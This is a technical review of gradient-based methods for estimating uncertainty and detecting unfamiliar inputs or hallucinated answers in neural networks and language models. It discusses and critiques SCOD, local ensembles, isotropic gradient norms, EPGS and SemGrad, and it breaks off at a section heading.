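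In the two-weight example, every training input has the form (a, a), so the Fisher matrix has curvature only along (1, 1). The curvature along (1, −1) is zero, so the inverse would be infinite in that direction. The usual fix is to add a constant to every eigenvalue, which corresponds to assuming in advance that very large weights are unlikely. The covariance in the example corresponds to a constant of 1 and a curvature of 99 from the data.

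The matrix is also very large. One network that Sharma and colleagues tested has about 11 million weights, so its full Fisher matrix would have about 125 trillion entries. Researchers therefore simplify it. A diagonal approximation ignores all relations between weights. In the two-weight example, this makes the familiar input look twice as uncertain as the unfamiliar one. Kronecker-factored approximations treat each layer separately and build its block of the matrix from two much smaller matrices. Other methods include only the last layer. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a random subset of the matrix's columns to estimate uncertainty in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step.

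*General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2025) compares the theoretical justifications for different covariances. Justifying the inverse Fisher matrix as a true covariance requires assuming, among other things, that training has a unique optimum, which is usually false for neural networks. But the same formula also gives a Mahalanobis distance between an input's gradient and the gradients of the training examples, and this interpretation requires only that gradients exist and that training has converged. The score can therefore measure unfamiliarity reasonably well even where it estimates variance poorly. Another choice, H⁻¹FH⁻¹, where H is the Hessian and F is the Fisher matrix, approximates how much a prediction would vary if single training examples were left out. Estimates of a training example's influence use the same inverse Hessian.

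Schmitt and colleagues tested a diagonal Fisher matrix on a smaller version of GraphCast, a weather model that predicts conditions six hours ahead and then repeats the step to forecast several days. They estimated the uncertainty of quantities computed from the forecasts, such as rainfall or wind power in a particular city, and checked the estimates against errors over four years of held-out weather. Training several networks and measuring how much they disagree, known as an ensemble, gave the best estimates on average. The delta method gave similar results and needed the least computation. A diagonal approximation can be useful even though it fails in the two-weight example.

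In *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, Nodet and George (2026) used the delta method to find out why a model is uncertain. They computed two variances for each prediction, one assuming that training labels are equally noisy everywhere and the other using the model's actual error on each training example. In tests on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, they gave one group of images random labels and removed another group from the training data. The ratio of the two variances identified test images from the mislabeled group with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.99. The better of the two variances identified images from the missing group less reliably, with AUROCs of 0.80 on digits and 0.69 on clothing.

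Nodet and George also used the variances to find misclassified images on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet, the two versions reached AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86, compared with 0.88 for an ensemble of ten networks. When they used only the last layer's weights, the AUROCs fell to 0.67 and 0.82. With GradNorm, by contrast, adding earlier layers made the score worse. This suggests that gradients from earlier layers can be useful when a covariance weights them properly. But the comparison has no baseline such as MSP, so it is unclear whether the gradients improved on the network's own output probabilities.

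### Directions that the training data left free

When the data barely constrain the weights along some directions, the inverse Hessian becomes unstable, because small errors in eigenvalues near zero cause very large changes in the estimated variance. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, use these directions to detect extrapolation. Changing the weights along them hardly affects the training loss, so the data provide no reason to prefer one setting over another, and a prediction that depends on the choice is underdetermined.

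Their method finds the m directions in which the loss curves most steeply, removes the part of the prediction's gradient that lies along them, and measures the length of what remains. Small random changes to the weights in the remaining flat directions produce a "local ensemble" of networks that fit the training data almost as well as the original. The standard deviation of these networks' predictions for an input is proportional to the measured length. In the two-weight example with m = 1, the method removes the direction (1, 1), so the familiar input scores 0 and the unfamiliar input scores 0.71.

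The Laplace variance can be written as a sum over all the Hessian's eigenvectors uⱼ, with eigenvalues λⱼ, which makes the difference clear:

Laplace variance: Σⱼ (uⱼᵀg)² / λⱼ

Squared local-ensemble score: Σⱼ₍ⱼ>ₘ₎ (uⱼᵀg)²

The local-ensemble score avoids dividing by tiny eigenvalues, but it depends on the cutoff m. If m is too small, the score includes directions that the data determine, and if m is too large, it misses some directions that the data leave undetermined. *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits* (2025) applies the same score to trainable quantum circuits and finds that a suitable cutoff exists when there is a clear gap between large and small eigenvalues.

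To test the theory, Madras and colleagues trained twenty networks on each of four small datasets, changing only the random seed. Their score's correlation with the networks' disagreement was 0.50 on one dataset and between 0.76 and 0.87 on the others. They also created features that were combinations of other features during training but varied independently in some test examples. These test examples were much like the input (1, 0) above, and local ensembles detected them better than methods that measured the distance to the nearest familiar example, including methods that measured it between activations.

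Results on photographs of celebrities were weaker. In one test, the training set included only men with eyeglasses and women without them, and the network predicted whether a photograph showed a man. The detector then had to find photographs that broke the pattern. The version based on the loss gradient reached an AUROC of 0.770, compared with 0.738 for a score based on the highest output probability. The version based on the prediction gradient, which the theory describes more directly, reached only 0.364. When the network predicted whether annotators had called a face attractive, the loss version scored about 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, with either eyeglasses or hats as the misleading feature. Across all four tests, the loss version rose and fell with the output-probability score, so the output may explain much of its success.

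SCOD, the method of Sharma and colleagues, replaces the sharp cutoff with a gradual one. For a network with a single numerical output, its score is proportional to

‖g‖² − Σⱼ [λⱼ/(λⱼ + c)] (uⱼᵀg)²

where ‖g‖² is the squared length of the gradient, uⱼ and λⱼ now come from the Fisher matrix of the training data, and c is the constant added to make the inverse stable. If λⱼ is much larger than c, the formula removes nearly all of the gradient along that direction. If λⱼ is much smaller, it removes almost nothing. In the two-weight example, it removes 99% of the squared gradient along (1, 1) and gives 0.02 and 0.505, the same values as the full covariance. For classifiers, SCOD also takes the output probabilities into account, since the same change in a raw score has less effect on a confident output.

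SCOD needs to store only the directions with large eigenvalues. It finds them in one pass over the training data, while maintaining a "sketch", a much smaller matrix made by multiplying the Fisher matrix by random ones. Sharma and colleagues tested it on tasks that included judging wine quality, with red wines as familiar inputs and white wines as unfamiliar ones, and estimating an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera on its wing. They trained the aircraft network on images from clear mornings and tested it on images from cloudy weather and other times of day.

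Among the methods that work on an already trained network, SCOD consistently gave the most informative scores, and it often matched an ensemble of five networks. It beat local ensembles by the widest margins on large networks, probably because its sketch estimates the important directions more accurately. On a task with rotated digits, removing more directions improved detection, but by smaller and smaller amounts. This is direct evidence that using a covariance can improve on the gradient's size alone.

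SCOD did less well on CIFAR-10 when it used the whole network. Its AUROC was above 0.9, but the entropy of the output probabilities scored higher. Restricting SCOD to the last 15% of the layers improved the result. Sharma and colleagues suggest that early layers learn features common to most natural images, so their curvature is less useful for recognizing unfamiliar ones. Nodet and George, however, found that using all layers helped to detect misclassified images. The two studies used different networks and approximations. They also had different goals, and the same layers may not be best for both.

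### Treating the covariance as the identity

Both local ensembles and SCOD need the training data, or at least a good sample of it. Outside researchers can rarely obtain this for a large language model. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, propose a drastic simplification. They assume that every weight has the same variance and that the weights vary independently, so that S is the identity matrix times an unknown constant. The constant does not affect how inputs rank within one model, so they set it to one. The delta method then becomes

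Var[p] ≈ gᵀg = ‖g‖²

The squared gradient norm is their epistemic score. Their aleatoric score is p(1 − p), the same variance that appears in ExGrad, and it requires only a forward pass.

The two-weight example shows what the simplification can lose.

| Score | Familiar input (1, 1) | Unfamiliar input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 0.02 | 0.505 |
| Diagonal of the covariance | 1.01 | 0.505 |
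| Local ensembles | 0 | 0.71 |
| Squared gradient norm | 2 | 1 |

Grünefeld and colleagues give three reasons to accept this risk: a covariance estimated from the wrong data may be worse than none, the true covariance may approach the identity in large networks, and similar simplifications have worked elsewhere.

Their argument about the wrong data has the best experimental support. A covariance estimated from substitute data makes the model look certain about whatever those data cover. Grünefeld and colleagues showed this with a small classifier whose two classes formed concentric rings, so that the top and bottom halves were equally difficult. The ratio of average uncertainty in the top half to that in the bottom half was 0.05 when they estimated the covariance from top-half data, 19 when they used bottom-half data, and 1.06 when they used the identity matrix instead.

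They found a milder version of the same problem in DistilBERT, a small language model they trained to sort online discussion posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection by topic. They estimated a covariance for its last layer from each of four subject areas (science, computers, recreation, and politics and religion), then compared the uncertainty rankings with those from a reference that pooled all four. The identity matrix had a rank correlation of 0.979 with the reference, while the covariances from single subject areas had correlations between 0.920 and 0.962. The computer posts produced the largest distortion. Relative to the reference, the covariance estimated from them gave much lower uncertainty on computer posts than on posts about politics and religion, with adjusted ratios of 0.28 and 1.88.

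Only two of the ten covariances that combined two or three subject areas produced smaller distortions between subjects than the identity did. A sample drawn in proportion from all four areas did better still, with a rank correlation of 0.984, so curvature helps when representative data are available. But all the correlations were high, and the test may have favored the identity because the reference includes a multiple of it, added to stabilize the inverse. The experiment also measured agreement with another approximation rather than with actual errors.

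The argument about large networks starts from their Hessians, which commonly have a few large eigenvalues and a great many near zero. Adding a constant c to each eigenvalue makes the inverse close to 1/c along every direction whose original eigenvalue was near zero, so the inverse resembles a multiple of the identity. Grünefeld and colleagues cite measurements on language models in which the added constant dominated the Hessian.

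But a covariance can be close to the identity in most directions and still be far from it in the ones that matter. The gradients of training examples are large along the directions with large eigenvalues, so a familiar input may have much of its gradient there. SCOD and local ensembles work by removing this part of the gradient. On the network for estimating an aircraft's position, the full version of SCOD kept only seven of about 11 million directions. Counting directions therefore cannot show whether the identity is a good approximation, which requires comparisons with better estimates of uncertainty.

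Grünefeld and colleagues cite as precedent methods for pruning datasets, tracing training influence and detecting unfamiliar images. One of the image detectors comes from *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2023), which replaces the Hessian with the identity in a last-layer Laplace approximation. With CIFAR-10, the new method had an AUROC of 0.900 on near images, compared with 0.895 for the best version that used curvature. The differences on the other five tests were no larger than 0.007, and one favored curvature. With ImageNet-200, the new method did slightly worse than MSP on both near and far images. These results indicate that last-layer curvature adds little to the detection of unfamiliar images, but they provide no evidence about gradients in the rest of the network.

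### Checking the approximation

For small models, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) can estimate the uncertainty without relying on gradients as a local approximation. It draws many weight settings in proportion to their plausibility, and the variance of their predictions is the estimate. Grünefeld and colleagues compared this variance with the squared gradient norm and the Laplace approximation on simple classification problems with two input variables and simple regression problems with one. The table gives rank correlations with the MCMC estimates.

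| Problem | Squared gradient norm | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, straight boundary | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two classes, XOR pattern | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Two classes, concentric rings | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Regression, linear | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Regression, nonlinear | 0.81 | 0.97 |

In the XOR pattern, opposite corners of a square belong to the same class. On three problems with more than two classes, the gradient norm did well, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97.

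The identity assumption made little difference in classification, where the Laplace approximation was barely more accurate. But neither method ranked the inputs well on the rings, probably because of something they share, such as the straight-line approximation to the prediction or the reliance on a single set of trained weights. A better covariance of the same kind would probably not have helped.

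In nonlinear regression, by contrast, using the identity clearly made the estimates worse. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 15,000 times the smallest, so the weights were far more certain in some directions than in others. The ordinary correlation with MCMC, which also reflects the size of the differences, was 0.73 for the gradient norm and 0.93 for Laplace. Grünefeld and colleagues attribute the smaller effect in classification to the function that turns raw scores into probabilities, which compresses the differences between directions.

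They then varied the size of the network on a rings problem. The rank correlation was 0.97 with 12 weights, 0.68 with 1,284, 0.82 at a size in between, 0.66 with 17,412, and 0.87 with about a million. The lower correlations at middle sizes fit their argument that the identity works for very small and very large models but not in between. However, the correlation recovered only partly in the largest network, and it was uneven across the middle sizes.

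MCMC takes too much computation for larger networks, so for sizes up to 67 million weights they used variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the plausible weights. Rank correlations stayed at 0.96 or above. The ordinary correlation again dipped, then rose from 0.64 with 1,284 weights to 0.79 with 266,000, but fell to 0.70 at the largest size. This weakens the claim that the approximation keeps improving with scale. The simpler distribution also assumes that weights vary independently, as the identity does, so the high rank correlations are less convincing than agreement with MCMC would be. The language models in their other experiments have billions of weights, far more than any network in these tests.

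### Why a distant input can look certain

Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not always detect unfamiliar inputs. For example, suppose a classifier with one weight, p = 1/(1 + exp(−wx)), has w = 1 after training on inputs close to zero. The gradient of p with respect to w is x · p(1 − p).

| Input x | Probability p | p(1 − p) | Gradient of p | Gradient of the raw score wx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
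| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 0.136 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 10 |

The input at 10 is the least familiar of the three, but its gradient is about 400 times smaller than the gradient at 1, because p(1 − p) shrinks much faster with distance than the factor x grows. A detector that treated small gradients as a sign of familiarity would rate this input as highly familiar. SCOD has the same problem here because it takes the output probability into account. The gradient of the raw score grows with distance, so a variance computed for that score would flag the input.

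Whether the low uncertainty is a mistake depends on how well the training data determine the weight. If the weight's standard deviation is 0.1, nearly every plausible weight gives a probability above 0.999 at x = 10, so the model really is certain there, even though it has no training data nearby. Grünefeld and colleagues make this point about linear classifiers in general and argue that failing to detect distant inputs does not show that an estimate of epistemic uncertainty is wrong.

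If the standard deviation is instead 0.5, about 2% of plausible weights are negative, and those give a probability near zero rather than near one. The standard deviation of the prediction is about 0.13, but the delta method gives 0.0002 because it assumes that the very shallow slope at w = 1 continues in a straight line. A low gradient can therefore occur when plausible models make similar predictions, or when their predictions differ in a way that can't be detected from the gradient at a single point. It does not show that the input resembles the training data.

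### Predicting wrong answers in language models

Grünefeld and colleagues also tested whether their scores predict errors in four language models that are small by 2026 standards: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 1B and Phi-4. For an answer with several tokens, they average the token probabilities and take the gradient of that average, which needs one backward pass. The models answered questions from TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether an answer was correct, averaged over the four models.

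| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Aleatoric, p(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic, squared gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric and epistemic combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

On TriviaQA, the epistemic score was barely better than guessing. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a model can memorize a false fact as firmly as a true one, leaving no uncertainty about it in the weights. This matches the stubborn hallucinations that Liew and colleagues describe. On TruthfulQA, the combined score was the best of those tested. Grünefeld and colleagues think uncertainty is more informative there because popular and truthful answers conflict. They think P(True) works less well there because the questions exploit beliefs the model may have absorbed.

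Most of the combined score's advantage came from the aleatoric score, which reached 0.60 without a backward pass. Adding the gradient norm raised this by about 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.054), and on TriviaQA the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The combined score also came from a classifier with two inputs, whereas the competing methods had one each. Semantic entropy did much worse than in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, so the ranking of methods may depend on the models and test conditions used here.

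The results behind these averages also differ widely between models. On TruthfulQA, the epistemic score reached 0.63 for Phi-4, better than any baseline for that model, but only 0.51 for Llama 2. On TriviaQA the order was reversed, with 0.42 for Phi-4 and 0.60 for Llama 2.

These differences make it hard to apply a detector trained on one model to another. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier to predict correctness from the gradient norms of three models and tested it on the fourth. Its average AUROC was 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA, slightly worse than guessing. Dividing the squared gradient norm by the squared size of the model's weights did not help.

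For Phi-4 on TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.63 when the classifier was trained on Phi-4's own answers and 0.37 when it was trained on answers from the other three models. The two values add up to one, as they do when a classifier reverses the same ranking. The classifier had learned from the other models that larger gradients go with correct answers, but for Phi-4 they went with wrong ones. A difference in scale between Phi-4 and the other models cannot explain this by itself, because AUROC depends only on how the answers rank. Differences in scale among the three training models could have contributed, however. If a model with larger gradients overall also answers more questions correctly, a classifier trained on the pooled answers can learn the wrong direction. Using the score on a new model therefore requires labeled answers from that model, at least to find out whether larger gradients go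 with correct or wrong answers.

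## How strongly an answer reacts to small disturbances

The squared gradient norm did little to predict wrong answers to factual questions. Two methods from 2026 instead measure how an answer responds to a disturbance. EPGS, by Liew and colleagues, adds noise to the question and measures how much the weight gradient changes direction. It is meant to catch stubborn hallucinations, which are false answers that a model repeats with high confidence. SemGrad measures how quickly the answer's probability changes with the model's internal representation of the question, and is intended for questions with several valid answers.

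### Flat and sharp minima

Training lowers the loss until it reaches a minimum, where small changes to the weights no longer help. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low in a wide region around it, and sharp if the loss rises steeply nearby. Suppose two models have one weight each, and their losses near a minimum at w = 0 are ½w² and 50w². Moving the weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 in the flat model and by 0.5 in the sharp one. The gradient grows from zero to 0.1 in the flat model and to 10 in the sharp one, since their curvatures are 1 and 100.

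Sharpness can be defined in several ways when a model has many weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) compares three: the volume of the region in which the loss stays nearly constant, the largest rise in loss within a small distance of the minimum, and the size of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The last two are closely related, because within a distance r of the minimum the loss rises by at most about ½λr², where λ is the largest eigenvalue.

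Since the 1990s, researchers have suspected that networks at flat minima do better on new data. One argument is that the loss on new data looks like a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, and a slight shift can raise the loss much more at a sharp minimum than at a flat one. *Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) describes this argument and then criticises it.

Liew and colleagues apply this idea to single answers. They suppose that a language model learns a well-known fact from many different texts, so many weights support it and slightly changing some of them makes little difference. A persistent hallucination would instead come from a few noisy examples and depend on precisely tuned weights. Both answers can have a high probability, but the false one should lie in a sharper region.

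### How EPGS works

Computing the Hessian for every answer would take far too long in a large model. Embedding-Perturbed Gradient Sensitivity (EPGS) uses noise in the question as a substitute. The noise goes into the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question, and this answer becomes the target.
2. A separate small model finds the named entity in the answer, and the loss includes only those tokens.
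3. A backward pass computes the gradient g for the weights in the last of the model's transformer blocks, the groups of layers that make up a language model.
4. After adding random noise to the question's embeddings, a further pass with the same target gives a second gradient, g′.

The score is

S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

The cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the clean gradient has norm 2 and its cosine similarity to the noisy gradient is 0.95, the score is 2 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.1. If the similarity drops to 0.4, the score rises to 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2, and the answer looks much more suspicious.

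The score S does not depend on the length of g′. If noise made the gradient ten times as long without changing its direction, S would be zero, even though the hypothesis predicts such growth in a sharp region. Liew and colleagues reply that a large added gradient will usually point in an unrelated direction and so change the direction of the total.

Restricting the loss to the entity helps when answers are full sentences, because words such as "was directed by" are easy to predict and weaken the signal. Without the restriction, Llama-2-7B's AUROC fell from 0.695 to 0.613 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. It fell by less than 0.01 on TriviaQA, where answers are usually short.

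### Results on language models

Liew and colleagues tested EPGS on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using four question sets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). EPGS had the highest AUROC in all twelve combinations of model and question set. With Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, it reached 0.813, compared with 0.723 for the next best method, EigenScore. EigenScore measures how much a model's hidden states vary between sampled answers. The smallest lead for EPGS was 0.005, with Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions.

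These results depend on how one decides that an answer is wrong. The main comparison used BERTScore, which automatically measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference. When Liew and colleagues judged answers by shared words instead, EPGS came first in only six of the twelve combinations. With Mistral on Natural Questions, its AUROC was 0.721, compared with 0.791 for semantic entropy. They blame the word-overlap measure, which can mark a correct paraphrase as wrong. But such labelling errors would normally lower every method's AUROC, and semantic entropy's rose in ten of the twelve combinations.

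A separate test focused on stubborn hallucinations. The team sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions whose answers agreed in meaning, whether right or wrong. The table gives AUROCs on these questions, with the best of the six competing methods in the last column.

| Model and questions | EPGS | Semantic entropy | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.687 |
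| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.737 | 0.584 | 0.622 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.675 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.663 | 0.695 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.592 | 0.664 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.766 | 0.715 | 0.761 |

EPGS's advantage over semantic entropy here is less impressive than it looks, because semantic entropy measures disagreement between answers and the selection removes most of it. EigenScore is at the same disadvantage. EPGS led the best competing method by almost 0.12 on SQuAD and by at most 0.03 elsewhere.

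To check the geometric explanation, Liew and colleagues computed the largest Hessian eigenvalue for 50 true answers and 50 stubborn hallucinations from Llama-3-8B. The eigenvalue correlated with the EPGS score (0.855) and was on average 2.5 times larger for the hallucinations. This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, though it comes from one model and a hundred answers.

### From noise to curvature

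The theoretical link between noise and curvature starts with the hidden state h that enters the last block. Noise in the question changes it by some amount Δh. For a weight matrix W that multiplies h, a change to the weights can have the same effect:

ΔW = W Δh hᵀ / ‖h‖²

A weight change ΔW chosen so that (W + ΔW)h = W(h + Δh) gives the same loss as adding the noise Δh to the input h. If the weights were at a minimum of the loss, shifting them by a small ν would produce a gradient of about Hν, where H is the Hessian. The length of this gradient is at most λ‖ν‖, where λ is the sharpness. Liew and colleagues conclude that the gradient under noise reveals the sharpness.

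But this is an upper bound, so a sharp minimum need not produce a large gradient. Suppose one minimum has curvatures of 100 and 1 along two directions, and another has a curvature of 10 along both. A shift of 0.1 along the flatter direction of the first gives a gradient of 0.1. The same shift at the second gives a gradient of 1, although its largest curvature is ten times smaller. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that EPGS ranks answers by sharpness, so the evidence for that claim has to come from the measured correlation.

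The proof also assumes that the clean gradient is zero. S would then be zero for every answer, true or false, because the clean gradient's norm is one of its two factors. The score therefore works only when this assumption fails. Real gradients are not zero, because training minimises the average loss over a huge amount of text, not the loss on one answer, and any probability below one leaves some gradient.

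A further gap concerns direction. The equivalent weight change gives the same loss as the noise, but not the same gradient. For a single token, the gradient for W is an error signal e multiplied by the hidden state h, so the cosine splits into a product:

cos(g, g′) = cos(e, e′) × cos(h, h′)

If noise leaves a cosine of 0.8 between the error signals and 0.5 between the hidden states, the cosine between the gradients is the product of the two, 0.4. Even if the error signal kept its direction, a shift in the hidden state h would raise the score, whereas changing W would not affect h. Part of the EPGS score therefore measures how far noise moves the activations, which two forward passes could show without any gradient.

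The derivation also requires small noise, but the default noise is very large. Its total norm is about 8 times that of the question's embeddings on Llama-2-7B, 14 times on Llama-3-8B and 47 times on Mistral-7B. Liew and colleagues take the good results with this much noise as a sign that sharpness is a large-scale feature of the loss. The noise may also hide the question, in which case EPGS compares an answer's gradient given the question with its gradient given almost nothing.

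The EPGS paper reports that detection varies by less than two per cent across noise levels from 0.001 to 1, but its own results for Llama-2-7B contradict this. The AUROC ranged from 0.692 to 0.798 on SQuAD and from 0.695 to 0.779 on Natural Questions. The default level of 0.1 gave the lowest AUROC of the four levels on both datasets, so the main results do not come from picking the most favourable setting. At the lowest level, the noise is only 8% as large as the embeddings, and the AUROC on SQuAD was 0.785. EPGS can therefore work with noise small enough for its derivation to be plausible.

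A comparison of different disturbances is harder to use because some of its entries are probably mistakes. Adding a neutral instruction such as "Please answer this:" gave the same AUROC as embedding noise, to four decimal places, in all six tests. Figures also repeat among other prompts. Real experiments are unlikely to produce so many exact matches.

### Curvature and confidence

Curvature may also differ between true and false answers simply because the model is more confident in one group than the other. Suppose a model chooses between two answers using a single raw score and gives its chosen answer probability p. The gradient of the loss with respect to that score has size 1 − p, and the curvature is p(1 − p). At p = 0.80 these are 0.20 and 0.16, and at p = 0.999 both are about 0.001. Both shrink as the model becomes more confident, whether or not the answer is true.

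In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) found that SAM, a training method that seeks flat minima, works poorly for language models. They split the Hessian into a part that depends on how the loss responds to the raw scores and a part that depends on the curvature of the network's function. A network can shrink the first part just by becoming more confident, even in a wrong answer. In their language models, SAM's attempts to reduce sharpness acted mainly on the first part, while in image models the two parts were roughly balanced.

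Confidence could therefore explain some of the correlation that Liew and colleagues measured. That sample included only answers with a probability above 0.8, but this still allows a wide range of confidence. In the two-answer model, curvature is 0.0196 at a probability of 0.98 and 0.0475 at 0.95, a ratio of 2.4. If the true answers were typically at 0.98 and the false ones at 0.95, this difference in confidence alone would nearly reproduce the observed factor of 2.5.

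One ablation in the paper suggests that confidence is not the whole explanation. With Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, EPGS reached 0.692 using the last transformer block but only 0.510 using the output layer, whose gradient depends most directly on the output probabilities. If confidence were all that mattered, the output layer should have done about as well. The paper does not compare EPGS with the probability of the named entity or with the clean gradient norm alone, which would be a clearer test.

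Confidence also limits what EPGS can detect. The score is at most twice the clean gradient norm, which approaches zero as the probability of the target approaches one. So a false answer given with near-total certainty would score close to zero, like a well-established fact.

### Is sharpness a meaningful property?

Dinh and colleagues showed that sharpness can change without any change in what a network computes. Many networks use units that output max(0, x). Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. Suppose a network computes w₂ max(0, w₁x), the input is 1, the correct output is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. With both weights equal to 1, the largest Hessian eigenvalue is w₁² + w₂² = 2. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, the network gives the same output as before for every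 input, but the eigenvalue is 100.01.

Liew and colleagues answer that they compare questions within one model whose weights stay fixed, so no rescaling happens between measurements. This avoids the problem of comparing different models, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If two questions use different units, rescaling one unit changes the sharpness for only one question. If a second unit of the same kind, with both weights equal to 1, handles a question whose input is 2, the eigenvalue for that question is 4 × (1 + 1) = 8. This question is sharper than the first when the first has an eigenvalue of 2, but flatter once rescaling raises the first question's eigenvalue to 100.01. Two models that behave identically could therefore rank the same questions by sharpness in opposite orders.

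The rescaling argument shows that sharpness need not track reliability, but it may still do so in practice. Granziol points out that the same rescaling can change gradients arbitrarily, yet training with gradients works well. Training may settle on scales that make sharpness informative, but only experiments can show whether it does for a given model.

Experiments on whole networks give mixed support to the link between flatness and generalisation. Granziol trained simple classifiers on handwritten digits with different penalties on large weights. The strongest penalty raised accuracy from 93.5% to 94.1% but also made the loss sharper, raising the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 12.3 to 15.8. This happened because the penalty kept the weights small and the outputs less confident. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found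 that standard ways of improving image classifiers often led to sharper minima, which could coincide with better accuracy and more reliable confidence. Both studies compare different networks, so they do not refute a claim about different answers from the same network, but they weaken the general theory behind it.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) examined how language models store what they recall. They estimated the average loss curvature of OLMo-2 7B over about 20 million tokens of text. Although a single memorised passage usually has high curvature, they found that the weight directions used for memorisation look flat on average, because each passage has its own steep direction. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one passage in ten thousand and zero for the rest has an average of only 0.01,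 while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average of 1.

Removing the directions with low average curvature made the model recite less training text. It also impaired arithmetic and the recall of facts, but logical reasoning and the ability to find facts in a supplied text remained largely intact. Merullo and colleagues infer that recalling a fact relies more on specialised directions than on general-purpose ones. This inference fits poorly with the idea that true facts have broad, redundant support, but it does not directly contradict the EPGS results, because they did not compare the curvature of individual true and false answers.

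Rare facts are a difficult case because they may appear only a few times in the training data, and the model may memorise them much as it would memorise an error. Liew and colleagues accept that EPGS may flag correct answers about rare facts, and they consider such caution desirable in high-stakes use. For an error detector, these flags are still false alarms, and the experiments do not measure how common they are.

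### When several answers are valid

SemGrad comes from *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* (2026), which begins with a problem that affects most weight-gradient scores. When a question has one correct answer, a small gradient for that answer is a sign that the model has learned it well. But if two answers are equally valid and the model correctly gives each a probability of 0.5, the loss for either answer still has a large gradient.

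The two gradients cancel when averaged, but a detector that uses only one answer cannot account for this. A language model can also produce far too many answers to average over them all. A large weight gradient may therefore reflect aleatoric uncertainty rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

SemGrad takes the gradient with respect to a hidden state that represents the question. The reasoning is that rewording a question should not change how likely each answer is. If a slight change to the representation strongly affects the answer's probability, the model has probably not learned the subject well. The score is

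SemGrad = (1/d) Σⱼ |∂/∂hⱼ Σₜ ωₜ log p(yₜ)|

where h is the chosen hidden state with d entries, and yₜ is the answer's token at position t. The weight ωₜ is the entropy of the model's prediction at that position. It gives less influence to tokens that the model finds easy to predict, such as the endings of words, and the backward pass treats it as a constant.

This does not fully solve the problem with multiple answers. If a slight change in the hidden state shifts probability from one valid answer to another, SemGrad will be high even though giving probability to both is correct. The score stays low only if the later layers keep those probabilities steady. The gradient also covers every direction the hidden state could move, including those that would turn the question into a different one. For example, a model that knows the directors of two films should change its answer when the question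 changes from one film to the other.

### Finding a hidden state that represents meaning

A language model has a hidden state for each token at each layer, and many of them reflect wording more than meaning. To choose among them, the SemGrad team defined the Semantic Preservation Score:

SPS = (average similarity between versions of the same question) − (average similarity between different questions)

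Similarity here is the cosine between hidden states at the same layer and at the same position counted from the end of the input. If the average cosine is 0.90 between versions of the same question and 0.30 between different questions, the score is 0.60. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.93, the score is only 0.02, because the hidden states for different questions are almost as similar as those for versions of the same question.

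The team used a language model to write five paraphrases of every question in three collections and computed the score for the last ten tokens of the input. In each of three models, one token position had the highest average score on all three collections. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B it was a formatting marker in the chat template, and for Mistral-Nemo 12B it was the last token of the user's question. Scores were near zero in the early layers and high in the deeper half. SemGrad therefore uses the hidden states at that position from the deeper half of the layers, except the last, which mainly serves to predict the next token.

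When the team computed SemGrad from other positions and layers of Llama and Qwen, hidden states with higher preservation scores gave better detection. This supports the choice of hidden state but does not prove that detection improves because the state preserves meaning. If the model draws much of its information about the question from one position, that position could have both a high preservation score and a strong effect on the answer.

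### Results of SemGrad and HybridGrad

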